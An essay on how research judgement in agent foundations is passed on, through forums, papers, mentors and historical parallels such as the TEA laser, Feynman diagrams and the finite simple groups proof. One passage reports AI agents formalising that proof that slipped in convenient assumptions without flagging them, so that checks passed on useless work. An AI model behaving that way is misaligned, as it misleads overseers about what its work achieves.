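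That audience could judge this claim better than most alignment researchers. Other speakers discussed imprecise probabilities, coordination between agents that must learn what the others know, and a new version of the link between good decision rules and Bayesian ones, which is close to the complete class theorem in Iliad's course. They would probably have noticed if Eisenstat had repeated earlier work or overlooked a standard objection. But a place on the programme is only weak evidence that they found no such problem, because workshop audiences rarely have time to check a proof.

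Academic critics can therefore take over much of the field's quality control, especially for decision theory and logical induction, where the literature is old and the claims are precise. They are less able to judge whether a result would help anyone build safer AI. A workshop on rational learning could reasonably accept a paper that is useless for alignment, and reviewers at a mathematics journal could reject Demski's theorems as too easy without considering whether his definition of fairness was a good one.

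Herrmann could judge both because he knows both literatures. He also co-wrote another Progic talk, which argued that causal claims can be reduced to claims about probability. Few people have this background, and some of them already mentor fellows, teach at seminars and edit the journal. Paying reviewers may persuade them to read more papers, but training more people to review will take longer.

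## The written canon on the Alignment Forum

People can read most of what the field has published without attending a conference or winning a fellowship. The canon, meaning the posts and papers that researchers expect each other to know, includes MIRI's papers, the *Embedded Agency* sequence and many forum posts, some with comment threads longer than the post. Nearly all of it is free, and readers can find most of it through the Alignment Forum.

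### From a specialist forum to a public one

The Alignment Forum grew out of MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates to about 2015. Scott Garrabrant's first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, included time for writing posts for the older forum, and he came to rely on such posts to stay motivated. In July 2018 the team behind LessWrong, a broader discussion site, released a test version of a replacement. Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the old forum was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. The team also wanted a wider scope, since agent foundations was only one approach to AI safety.

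The Alignment Forum opened that October with the first post of *Embedded Agency*. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the developers worked with MIRI to copy everything from the old forum and redirect its addresses.

Only 50 to 100 people could post on the Alignment Forum at first, most of them at research organisations. But whatever they write there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. Members can promote an outsider's post or comment to the Alignment Forum, and someone whose work they promote often becomes a candidate for membership. A student could therefore argue with Demski in public and slowly earn membership, whereas MIRI's workshops had required an invitation.

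Newcomers still have to find their own way through the material. MIRI's research guide lists textbooks and papers to study, but one person who planned to design clearer study paths compared the existing resources to a map of a mountain range that showed learners the peaks but not the easiest trail for someone with their background.

### How votes decide what newcomers find

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the total, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays them. Habryka describes two scores, one combining karma from both sites and one specific to Alignment Forum members. A beginner can use the second to see what specialists thought of a post popular with everyone else.

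Writing that many people can follow tends to get more votes. Altair's 2025 essay on the nature of the field had 114 points and 25 comments about a month after he posted it. On LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page, Kosoy's April 2026 post introducing a paper on sequence prediction has 82 points and two comments, and a 2023 post on games in mortal populations has 31 points and no comments. Kosoy's post shows that technical work can attract votes, but some people may have voted for it because they trust her. A newcomer can't tell from the score whether anybody worked through the proofs.

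LessWrong also holds a yearly review to pick out posts that have lasted. A post becomes eligible only at the end of the following year, so that people have time to find out whether it was useful. The site then features about fifty winners. LessWrong's developers hope the review judges lasting value better than karma does. They also publish forecasts of the results, which gave Altair's essay a 14% chance of a place.

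The delay helps, because a definition that looked promising in March may have proved flawed by the following December. But posts on agent foundations compete with essays on every other subject LessWrong's readers enjoy, and fifty places leave little room for a small field. A student who reads only the winning posts will miss most of the field's technical work.

### A result that text passes on in full

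*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is probably the canon's best example of knowledge that a reader can get entirely from text. It addresses how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to check. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion counts as true. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

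"Logical Induction" replaces this ideal with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a process such as a computer that lists theorems in order of proof length gradually reveals which sentences are true. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, and the number of steps a trader can use on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

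A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $5 by then, the most it could have lost. By day 110 it is $55 ahead and still gaining 50 cents a day, so this market is not a logical inductor.

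Traders can profit even from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. A trader might buy ten shares in each of two such sentences, at 20 and 30 cents a share, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, although no proof will ever show which one is true. To avoid repeated losses of this kind, the reasoner has to learn how sentences relate to each other as well as which ones are true.

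Most of the paper derives other kinds of good reasoning from this one rule. For example, the price of each sentence has to converge. If a price kept dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40 cents. The price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" has to approach 10 cents as n grows, provided no fast program can predict the digits. If it kept falling to 5 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, win about once in ten attempts, and gain 5 cents a share on average.

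The reasoner also has to handle sentences about itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the reasoner with no safe price. "Logical Induction" therefore requires every trader to change its orders gradually as prices change, so that between the price at which it buys and the price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither. The logical inductor relies on this. It combines the traders into a single large one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

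"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had proposed for good reasoning about mathematics. Its algorithm was designed to have two of these, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and the paper proves that ten more follow. No algorithm could have all 17, because some of them conflict. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is far too slow to use and has no way of deciding what to think about.

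Other researchers have built on the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) restates the algorithm in new notation and explores ways to run prediction markets on questions that nobody can settle. It also explains why a simpler market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence would merely predict what people can prove. The people who wrote it may have talked to MIRI's researchers, but they didn't need to, because the 2016 paper contains the definition, the algorithm and the proofs.

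### What the paper leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that their method works partly because its traders don't need opinions about the world. If a sentence and its negation are both cheap, a trader can buy both and make money without knowing what either means. But the paper mostly just cites the group's earlier attempts. The citations show that Garrabrant co-wrote three other papers on the problem in 2016, but not why this approach replaced the others.

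Garrabrant told much of the missing story in a forum post of about a thousand words, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In 2013 he had the idea of repairing inconsistent probabilities by finding sentences whose probabilities should add up to one and repeatedly adjusting those probabilities until they did. He described it to Demski, whom he knew from a local LessWrong meet-up and who turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own. They studied it together for months and gave up when they realised that learning "if A, then B" could sharply lower the probability of B. That is absurd, because the new fact rules out only cases in which B is false.

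In August 2014, the two discussed the digits of pi with MIRI's researchers, and soon afterwards Garrabrant set himself a test. A good algorithm should give a probability of about 30% to the claim that a certain kind of enormous number begins with a 1, if no fast program can work out the answer. He and his local group failed for about six months before he found an ugly algorithm that passed. He then noticed that the probability it gave a single sentence might never converge. He had another algorithm, based on Demski's, whose probabilities did converge, so he looked for one that would both converge and pass the test. He hoped this would force him to find something less ugly.

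In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both requirements followed from a single rule: no gambler who can see the probabilities should be able to win without limit from a finite stake. His colleague Jessica Taylor suggested letting the gamblers change their bets only gradually, and they had the core of the result that same day.

A student can learn judgement from this history that the paper doesn't teach. For example, one absurd consequence may be enough reason to drop a proposal, and two partial successes may be special cases of something simpler. But Garrabrant covers nearly three years very briefly and doesn't describe any of the ideas that failed during those six months.

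One commenter said the market idea seemed to come from nowhere, and asked how much it owed to Dutch-book theorems, which show that someone whose probabilities break the usual rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Nobody in the thread answered, but the paper calls those arguments a key inspiration. A student who reads both texts can learn part of the answer, though neither explains why Garrabrant made the connection when he did.

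Researchers continued to debate the criterion in comment threads. If a logical inductor runs forever, its prices settle on final values. A market that used those final values from the start would not be a logical inductor, because some trader could exploit it. One commenter on a later summary of the paper found this troubling. A researcher replied that it was puzzling but far from damning, and described unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a looser criterion that allows such a market. Recalling the theorem from memory, the researcher said that the two criteria are equivalent if an algorithm has to satisfy them for every possible source of proofs, and thought that the paper should have focused on algorithms of this kind.

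That reply gives a good reason to prefer one definition over another, but few students will see it, because it is in the comments on somebody else's summary.

### Texts that try to pass on judgement

Some parts of the canon are meant to teach readers how to think about the problems. MIRI announced *Embedded Agency*, along with a shorter illustrated version, on the day the Alignment Forum opened. Garrabrant and Demski present few results in it and mostly explain why certain questions confuse them. They show, for instance, why the obvious fix for the five-and-ten problem fails. A reader who has seen several fixes fail will start to look for the same flaw in the next one, which is close to what an experienced colleague would teach them. But a reader with a new idea still needs someone to tell them whether it repeats an old failure.

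Eliezer Yudkowsky set a much harder standard for core alignment researchers in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a 2022 post on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. In his view, they had to be able to write the list from scratch without being prompted, and reading it and agreeing with it was not enough. He complained that nobody else had written such a list, although he had worked on the problem for more than twenty years and had tried hard to replace himself.

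If Yudkowsky is right, this is strong evidence that text is a poor way to pass on judgement, because he had already published an enormous amount about how he thinks. Paul Christiano disagreed. He thought Yudkowsky's choice of points mostly reflected his own interests, and that other people were making more careful arguments elsewhere. A report by Christiano's Alignment Research Center had described at least ten difficulties of the same kind, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's.

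Christiano's argument is stronger. Someone could have learned from Yudkowsky how to find fatal flaws and then used the skill on different problems, without wanting to write a list. Yudkowsky's test also stopped working once he published the post, since nobody who has read it can show that they would have written it unprompted. A fairer test would be to give people a new proposal for aligning AI and count the serious flaws they find before anyone mentions them.

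### An essay that did not persuade

Altair wrote *Agent foundations* in August 2025 for people who wonder why the field has no experiments. He admitted at the start that he had not communicated the ideas well, and asked readers to help. He compares the question to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He wants to understand something in the real world, but his work is almost entirely mathematical, and he still isn't sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. He thinks he already has enough information about agents, partly from decades of ordinary life and partly from "intensive interactions with other researchers". Most of his readers haven't had those conversations, so they have less reason to share his confidence.

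The most popular reply, which was longer than the essay, came from someone outside AI safety whom the site now identifies only as anonymous. The critic was glad that Altair had tried, but found the essay as unsatisfying as virtually every other post that tries to explain the field. At first the critic blamed the subject rather than the writers, but added in a footnote that agent foundations is hard to explain because it doesn't make sense. The critic wanted a theory that could be used to work out in which ways people resemble ideal agents and in which ways they don't.

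The essay caused some of the confusion. Altair had written in it that he couldn't usefully experiment on existing AI models because they don't display what he is trying to understand. In the comments he explained that he had meant experiments such as training a neural network, that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Someone who had read only the essay could reasonably have thought he didn't want such a theory. The critic accepted that Altair's aim was to reduce the danger from AI, but still did not think the essay made the connection to that aim clear.

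A reader who replied to Altair's post *Agent foundations* had read enough to quote several earlier discussions, but one of the quotations was out of date. In it, Richard Ngo warned against treating intelligence like physics. Ngo joined the thread to explain that he had since changed his mind dramatically and now held something close to the view he had criticised. About a month after Altair published the post, Ngo's correction had 4 points and the reply that quoted him had 44. That reply was the top comment, so a newcomer who read no further would not learn that Ngo had changed his mind.

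Most of the disagreement probably comes from the state of the field. Altair did not yet have a theory with strong claims, so he had no successful prediction to show the critic, however well he wrote. Cole Wyeth came closest to offering one when he mentioned an experiment in which a language model got better at predicting text after first being trained on artificial data. The data was based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which AIXI also builds on. But Wyeth had not yet looked into the experiment and called the connection very loose.

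People who sympathise with Altair also disagree about what the field is. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* approves of Dovetail's mission but concludes from the comments that the question is unsettled. Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* (2026) dismisses the demand for empirical grounding as a meaningless compromise. Readers can't learn the field's standards from text if its members haven't agreed on them.

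### Arguments, interviews and open calls

Finished papers leave out most of the thinking behind them, so some researchers also publish conversations. Even a short exchange can correct a mistake that might otherwise last for months. In the comments on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a reader asked Demski whether "tiling" meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski replied that an agent might preserve the properties that matter for safety and radically change everything else. He also worried that "copying" suggests something outside the agent does the copying, when the real difficulty is trust.

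Longer dialogues show people thinking before they have reached a conclusion. In *Empirical vs Mathematical Joints of Nature*, from 2024, Altair and a collaborator discuss a possible study of how chaos theory acquired its paradigm. Altair isn't sure what a paradigm would be in a field closer to mathematics than to science. He considers whether it might just be a set of methods that people agree will solve problems. He had a more definite position to defend in his 2025 essay, so the dialogue is a better guide to what had puzzled him.

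Dialogues can also show how much remains unwritten. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of ideas, and that people should hold them to different standards. He thought a proper explanation would need a series of posts he had no time to write. Collins calls knowledge like this, which could be written down but hasn't been, relational.

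Interviewers can ask the questions that a curious colleague would. Daniel Filan, whom Garrabrant and colleagues thank in the logical induction paper, hosts *AXRP*, a podcast in which researchers discuss their work at length. Its transcripts are on the Alignment Forum, so people can search them. Filan (2021) advised listeners to read or watch something on the mathematics of finite factored sets before hearing Garrabrant discuss it, so the interview could start with how the theory relates to existing work on causality. In February 2026, *AXRP* released a two-and-a-half-hour interview with Caspar Oesterheld on games between programs that can read each other's source code. In the episode notes, Oesterheld comments on something he said two hours in, so listeners can see an expert reconsider an answer.

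Recordings are much less useful without a transcript. Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, gave a talk in 2016 called *Logical induction progress in AI alignment*. The organisers' page for the talk has no transcript, only an invitation for a volunteer to make one.

Demski's public research calls let people hear the work before it has produced results. He had tried this a little by the time he left MIRI, and felt it was going well. On such a call, a student might hear him propose a definition, find a problem with it and decide whether to repair it, and could ask him why. This is much closer to an apprenticeship than reading the paper a year later. But the student might have to attend for months before hearing him abandon a whole line of research. Later students will get little from the calls unless somebody records and edits them, which Demski found difficult with his 2025 group.

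### Language models as explainers

A student who gets stuck on a proof can now ask a language model instead of waiting for a researcher to reply. Much of the canon is public, so it is probably in the models' training data. Models that can prove famous conjectures should also be able to explain why a trader profits from a price that never settles.

Language models may be less reliable on facts about the field itself. The Alignment Forum entry in LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, lists Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander among the forum's prominent researchers. Christiano is a sensible choice, but Alexander is a psychiatrist best known for his blog. A newcomer would have no reason to doubt the entry. Still, this is one mistake in one article, and a student who asked a current model about a particular paper might well get much better answers.

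Models are most likely to mislead students about why researchers chose one definition over another. A model can explain why Garrabrant and Demski dropped their first proposal, because Garrabrant wrote down the reason. But his history doesn't include which ideas failed during the six months that followed, so a model asked about them might make up a plausible answer. A model could also repeat an opinion that its author has abandoned, such as Ngo's, if the old version is easier to find than the correction.

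Researchers could test this easily, because most of the people who wrote the canon are still around to mark the answers. Demski could write twenty questions about why he rejected particular definitions, including ten he has answered in public and ten he hasn't. A good explainer would answer the first ten correctly and the rest with "I don't know." A model that failed this test could still help students search. For example, it might lead them to the comment about the looser version of logical induction, which they could read for themselves.

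### Forum posts and journal papers

The founders of the Alignment Forum considered a more traditional venue. According to the EA Forum, they might have invested in a conference or journal if they had started twenty years earlier, but they believed an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

Feedback can come faster on the Alignment Forum than through published proceedings. Altair received detailed objections to his essay within weeks, while the first ILIAD proceedings took more than eight months. But a forum post gets a thorough review only if the right person happens to take an interest. The post on mortal populations still had no comments more than three years after it appeared. An editor has to look for reviewers even when a paper is obscure, although the Alignment Journal has found that finding them can take a while.

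Papers are also easier for other academics to find. The full logical induction paper is more than 120 pages long. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a much shorter account a year later and used a term that philosophers already had for the problem. A philosopher who searches for that term can find the theorem without having heard of the Alignment Forum, but probably won't come across Garrabrant's history of how he arrived at it.

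The forum's old posts survived the move in 2018, but some depend on material that the forum doesn't store. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* relies on definitions in a separate file, which he keeps on GitHub. If that file disappeared, readers would have to reconstruct the notation, possibly without help from Benson-Tilsen, who no longer works in the field. An editor would probably have asked him to include the definitions in the post. The site also no longer shows the name of the commenter who criticized Altair, so a student who wants to continue the argument doesn't know whom to ask.

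A forum is still a better place than a journal for the reasons behind a result. Few journals would print the story of Garrabrant's walk to work, or a researcher's half-remembered theorem about a definition the original paper might have used instead. Garrabrant wrote his history of logical induction only because several people had asked him how it came about. Other researchers could write a similar post whenever they publish a paper, while they still remember what they tried first.

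## What other sciences show about passing on tacit knowledge

Nobody has followed newcomers to agent foundations long enough to say which of them acquired good judgement, or from whom. Studies of other sciences provide better evidence. Sociologists and historians have traced how particular skills moved from one group to another, and economists have measured what happened to students and colleagues when a government dismissed professors or a leading scientist died.

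### Building a laser from written instructions

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got above about half that pressure. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days. Collins (1974) studied how other laboratories learned to build one in *The TEA Set*. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

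Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. He mapped 12 transfers of knowledge, and in four of them someone had gone to work or study at the source laboratory.

Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always showed that its authors had done the work, but never gave enough detail for anyone else to do it. Scientists who received visitors often answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask went home without the missing details.

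Other gaps remained because nobody had noticed them. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes the large capacitor that powers the laser. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

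Experts could also pass on requirements that didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes, and the impression that it had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail in a laser that also worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

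In Collins's later terms, this is mostly relational knowledge. A sentence about the capacitor could have passed it on, but only after somebody noticed that the length of its lead mattered. One builder had four theories of how the laser worked, and they contradicted each other. Similarly, a theorist who has never wondered why they distrust a certain kind of definition will leave the reason out of a write-up, even if they want to share it.

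Collins also found that nobody could teach the skill secondhand. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser, and two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one failed. This suggests that peer teaching of the kind AFFINE tried may not work, at least when participants are repeating a mentor's judgement and not a published theorem. The same concern applies to a mentor like Altair, who had no result of his own when he took on his first fellows. Nobody in agent foundations has the equivalent of a working laser, so the closest equivalent is probably a teacher who has taken at least one problem from first confusion to finished result, as Garrabrant did with logical induction.

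The British laboratories competed with each other and shared little. In eight of the 21 possible pairs, the laboratories did not know they were working on the same device. When Collins told them, they made no new contacts. Most of the help within Britain came from a government defence laboratory that was far enough ahead not to fear competition. Agent foundations researchers have a stronger reason to help each other, since they all want AI to go well, but they also apply to the same few funders.

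Seven laboratories and one device are not much evidence about science in general, and Collins says he chose a case likely to illustrate his argument. The laser was new, so its builders had not learned the relevant skills in training, and a problem with equipment is easier to see than a problem with a concept. Surveys had suggested that theorists don't think they learn much outside formal channels. Collins replies that people may not notice where they learned something, which is true but hard to test. He also accepts that someone could have reinvented the laser without help.

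A later article on the TEA laser supplied some of what earlier papers had left out, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group that decided to follow it still began by telephoning the people who wrote it to check that the tolerances were right.

Western laboratories took about 20 years, until the summer of 1999, to repeat Russian measurements of how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of this delay to tacit knowledge.

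### A method that needs only pencil and paper

In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser tests whether theorists, who have no apparatus to build, can pass on their methods well in writing. He follows the spread of Feynman diagrams after the Second World War. A Feynman diagram is a line drawing of particles meeting and separating. Each drawing stands for one term in a long calculation, and a physicist who knows the rules can turn the lines and junctions directly into mathematics.

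Richard Feynman presented his diagrams to a small meeting of leading physicists in 1948, and most of them were baffled. Freeman Dyson, who had spent a lot of time with Feynman, understood the diagrams better. In 1949 he published papers that derived the rules and explained how to use them, so instructions were in print almost from the start. Dyson was then coaching a group of postdoctoral researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They practised calculations together, then took jobs at other universities and taught the method to their students.

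Kaiser finds that people still learned the diagrams mainly through this kind of personal contact for years after the instructions appeared. He also finds that the method changed as it spread. Students in different departments drew the diagrams differently and used them for different kinds of problems, and their habits resembled their teachers'.

Physicists around Sin-Itiro Tomonaga in Tokyo were one exception. They took up the diagrams with much less contact, but they had been developing similar methods and already had most of the background that Dyson's postdocs were getting in person. Kaiser's evidence is historical, so he can't compare physicists who met a user of the diagrams with equally able ones who only read the papers. The people Dyson taught were also among the most promising physicists of their generation.

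The history is encouraging for short fellowships whose participants go on to teach. Dyson's postdocs were in Princeton for only a year or two, yet they and their students spread the technique through much of American physics. But that technique gave answers that other physicists could compare with experiments. A fellow who leaves Demski's stream with a feeling for which definitions of trust are promising has no such results to show a sceptical colleague. The differences between departments are also a reason to send newcomers to several mentors, since each will pass on personal habits along with the method.

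### A proof that only a few people understood

The closest parallel to agent foundations comes from pure mathematics, in the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

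About 100 mathematicians wrote some 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles, to prove that the list of finite simple groups is complete. *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Testa, 2026) outlines the strategy of the proof.

  1. Suppose that some finite simple group is not on the list, and take the smallest one.

  2. Every smaller group inside it is then made of pieces that are on the list.

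  3. By a theorem that Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963, the group must contain an involution, a transformation that changes nothing when done twice.

  4. Study the members of the group for which it makes no difference whether they come before or after the involution. Their structure often leaves only a few possibilities for the whole group.

  5. Show, case by case, that each possibility is already on the list.

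The last step takes up most of the pages because it covers a huge number of cases, and many of the arguments work for only one case.

Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, declared the proof finished in the early 1980s. It still had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. By 2015 Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon were between 66 and 71. According to Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes*, they may have been the only people alive who understood the proof. Even Solomon, who had studied it his whole career, doubted that anyone had read all of it.

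Mathematicians could have gone on citing the theorem after the four had died, but they would have had to take it on trust, and nobody would have known how to repair the proof if a mistake turned up. Remmert and Waldecker, who research the history of the classification, write in *Big mathematics* (2026) that it interests them partly because trust and consensus played such a large role. Solomon complained that most people already treated the theorem as a black box.

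### What the rewriting saved

Gorenstein saw the danger early, and in the 1980s he recruited Lyons and then Solomon to write a second-generation proof that would put the argument in one place, remove repetition and use one style throughout. Solomon said a major purpose was to make the proof "accessible to people" (Thomas 2015, *Rewriting the enormous theorem*). The team at first hoped to cut the proof to 3,000 or 4,000 pages, but by 2015 Solomon expected 6,000 or 7,000.

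The series' first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death. The tenth, Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon's *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10* (2023), completes the treatment of a class that includes 11 of the 26 sporadic groups. It covers only the first case of one of its main theorems, so the series was still unfinished more than 40 years after Gorenstein recruited his co-authors, compared with roughly 30 years for the original proof.

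The rewriting also produced a new expert. Inna Capdeboscq became interested in group theory when she took a class from Solomon, who later asked her to help with some missing pieces of the sixth volume. She was a co-author by the tenth. She had a plan from her senior colleagues and unsolved parts of a real problem to work on, which is close to what Altair hopes fellows will get from writing explainers. But she was one of very few, because Solomon and Lyons found it hard to recruit younger mathematicians, who thought the theorem was finished and wanted to prove something new.

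Agent foundations has the opposite recruiting problem, with plenty of open questions and too few people to supervise work on them. But it is in a better position than group theory was, because most of MIRI's former researchers are decades from retirement and have far fewer than 15,000 pages to rewrite. The group theorists' experience suggests that the people who did the work should start rewriting it now, with a junior co-author who will have to ask why each step is there.

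### What a computer-checked proof preserves

A computer can now preserve a proof without help from a successor. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write out every step of a proof and a small program checks it. In March 2026 Testa still called formalising the classification a daunting challenge. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes how a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, which included Testa, then used an AI system to formalise four major theorems on the way to it. The first was the Feit–Thompson theorem, which had once taken 15 people six years to formalise. The team wrote more than 994,000 lines of code in about seven months, but one member thought the full classification was still a very long way off, according to Han's *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (2026).

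That was in early September. On 26 October the company Axiom released a complete proof in Lean. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days under the direction of Axiom's engineers and mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the proof's length as about 43.1 million lines, or roughly 860,000 pages at 50 lines to a page.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof is based on the original articles, not the second-generation books. The proof therefore tested the literature that people had feared would become impossible to check. Axiom had to deal with 34 notable problems in that literature. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the tools for the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was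 true but its published proof was wrong.

The argument assumed that a certain operation, applied to groups in one family, would only produce simple groups from the same family. The agents found a counterexample. To find another route, Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, according to Jiqizhixin's *Dozens of Agents Take On Mathematics' Giant Project in 24 Days* (2026). The key idea came from a theory Solomon published in 1976. The agents built a new result on it and completed the proof, although Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter proof that did not need the new result. So two of the four experts whom people had worried about losing were still useful in 2026, even to a company with dozens of agents. Without them, the agents might still have found a repair, perhaps more slowly.

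The agents also needed supervision that resembled research judgement. Early on, they often proved a statement by adding a convenient assumption without flagging it. Lean accepted these proofs because each one was valid given the assumption, but they were no use for the classification. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. One day in mid-October, the agents wrote code nonstop but finished only one stage of the proof, because nobody could tell which of their small results helped to complete the whole proof. Axiom then broke the remaining problems into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together.

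Lean also can't check whether a definition means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The attempted statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the classification, the definitions that give the final statement its meaning are in about 5,600 lines, which a person can read and compare with what mathematicians have long meant by each group.

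Agent foundations would gain less from this technology because the field has no accepted definition of trust to compare a formal one with. Its theorems are short, and an AI system could probably formalise most of Demski's in an afternoon. If Demski and Eisenstat stopped work, Lean could preserve their proofs but not their reasons for changing the definitions.

### Students and colleagues after the dismissals of 1933

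In all of these cases, we can't separate the effect of a mentor's teaching from the effect of which students the mentor attracts. An ideal experiment would take mentors away from some students at random. Something close to this happened in Germany in 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from the universities.

In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. About 18% of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts. Göttingen, one of the best departments in the world, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost nobody. The government did not dismiss professors based on how promising their students were, so the dismissals give better evidence than a comparison of alumni.

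Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that didn't. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the share of students who publish in a leading journal falls from 50% to 30% in the first group and from 40% to 35% in the second. The general chaos of the time could explain part of both falls, but the loss of professors is the most likely explanation for the 15-point difference between them. Comparing changes also removes the effect of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract better students.

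He found that when the quality of a department's professors, measured by citations of their work, rose by one standard deviation, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average department and a strong one.

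Mathematics in the 1930s needed little equipment, so this is probably the most relevant causal evidence for a theoretical field. It supports giving newcomers access to the best researchers available. It doesn't establish that the professors passed on taste, because they also wrote references and knew who was hiring. The students worked with them for years, so the effect of ten weeks in a MATS stream could be much smaller. A student who lost a supervisor in 1933 was also trying to finish a doctorate under a dictatorship, which may have made the loss harder to overcome.

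In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs but lost outstanding colleagues in their own department with those who lost none. He found no sign that losing these colleagues reduced a scientist's output. Neither the number nor the quality of local colleagues seemed to matter.

The two results differ mainly because doctoral students are still learning how to choose a problem and usually depend on a few people in one building. Established scientists already know how to choose one and can write to specialists in other cities. But an earlier version of Waldinger's second study found that physicists produced about an eighth less after losing a co-author, and chemists about a sixth less. Working with someone therefore seems to matter much more than having an office near theirs.

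If the same is true of agent foundations, the closure of MIRI's team harmed its members' research less than it harmed the people who might have learned from them. Demski and Garrabrant can still argue at conferences, but a newcomer in 2026 can't join the team in Berkeley. We can infer little about AFFINE's seminar from the result for professors, because the seminar's participants were beginners and Waldinger's scientists had finished their training.

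Later work mostly agrees. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with wartime bombing. Departments that lost scientists were still producing less decades later, whereas those that lost buildings recovered. Star scientists were especially hard to replace because they attracted other good scientists. This is consistent with the dismissals having no effect on the colleagues who remained, since weaker hiring can make a department decline even if each person in it works as well as before. MIRI hired several people who had come to its workshops to work with its researchers, so it probably also attracted good researchers to the field.

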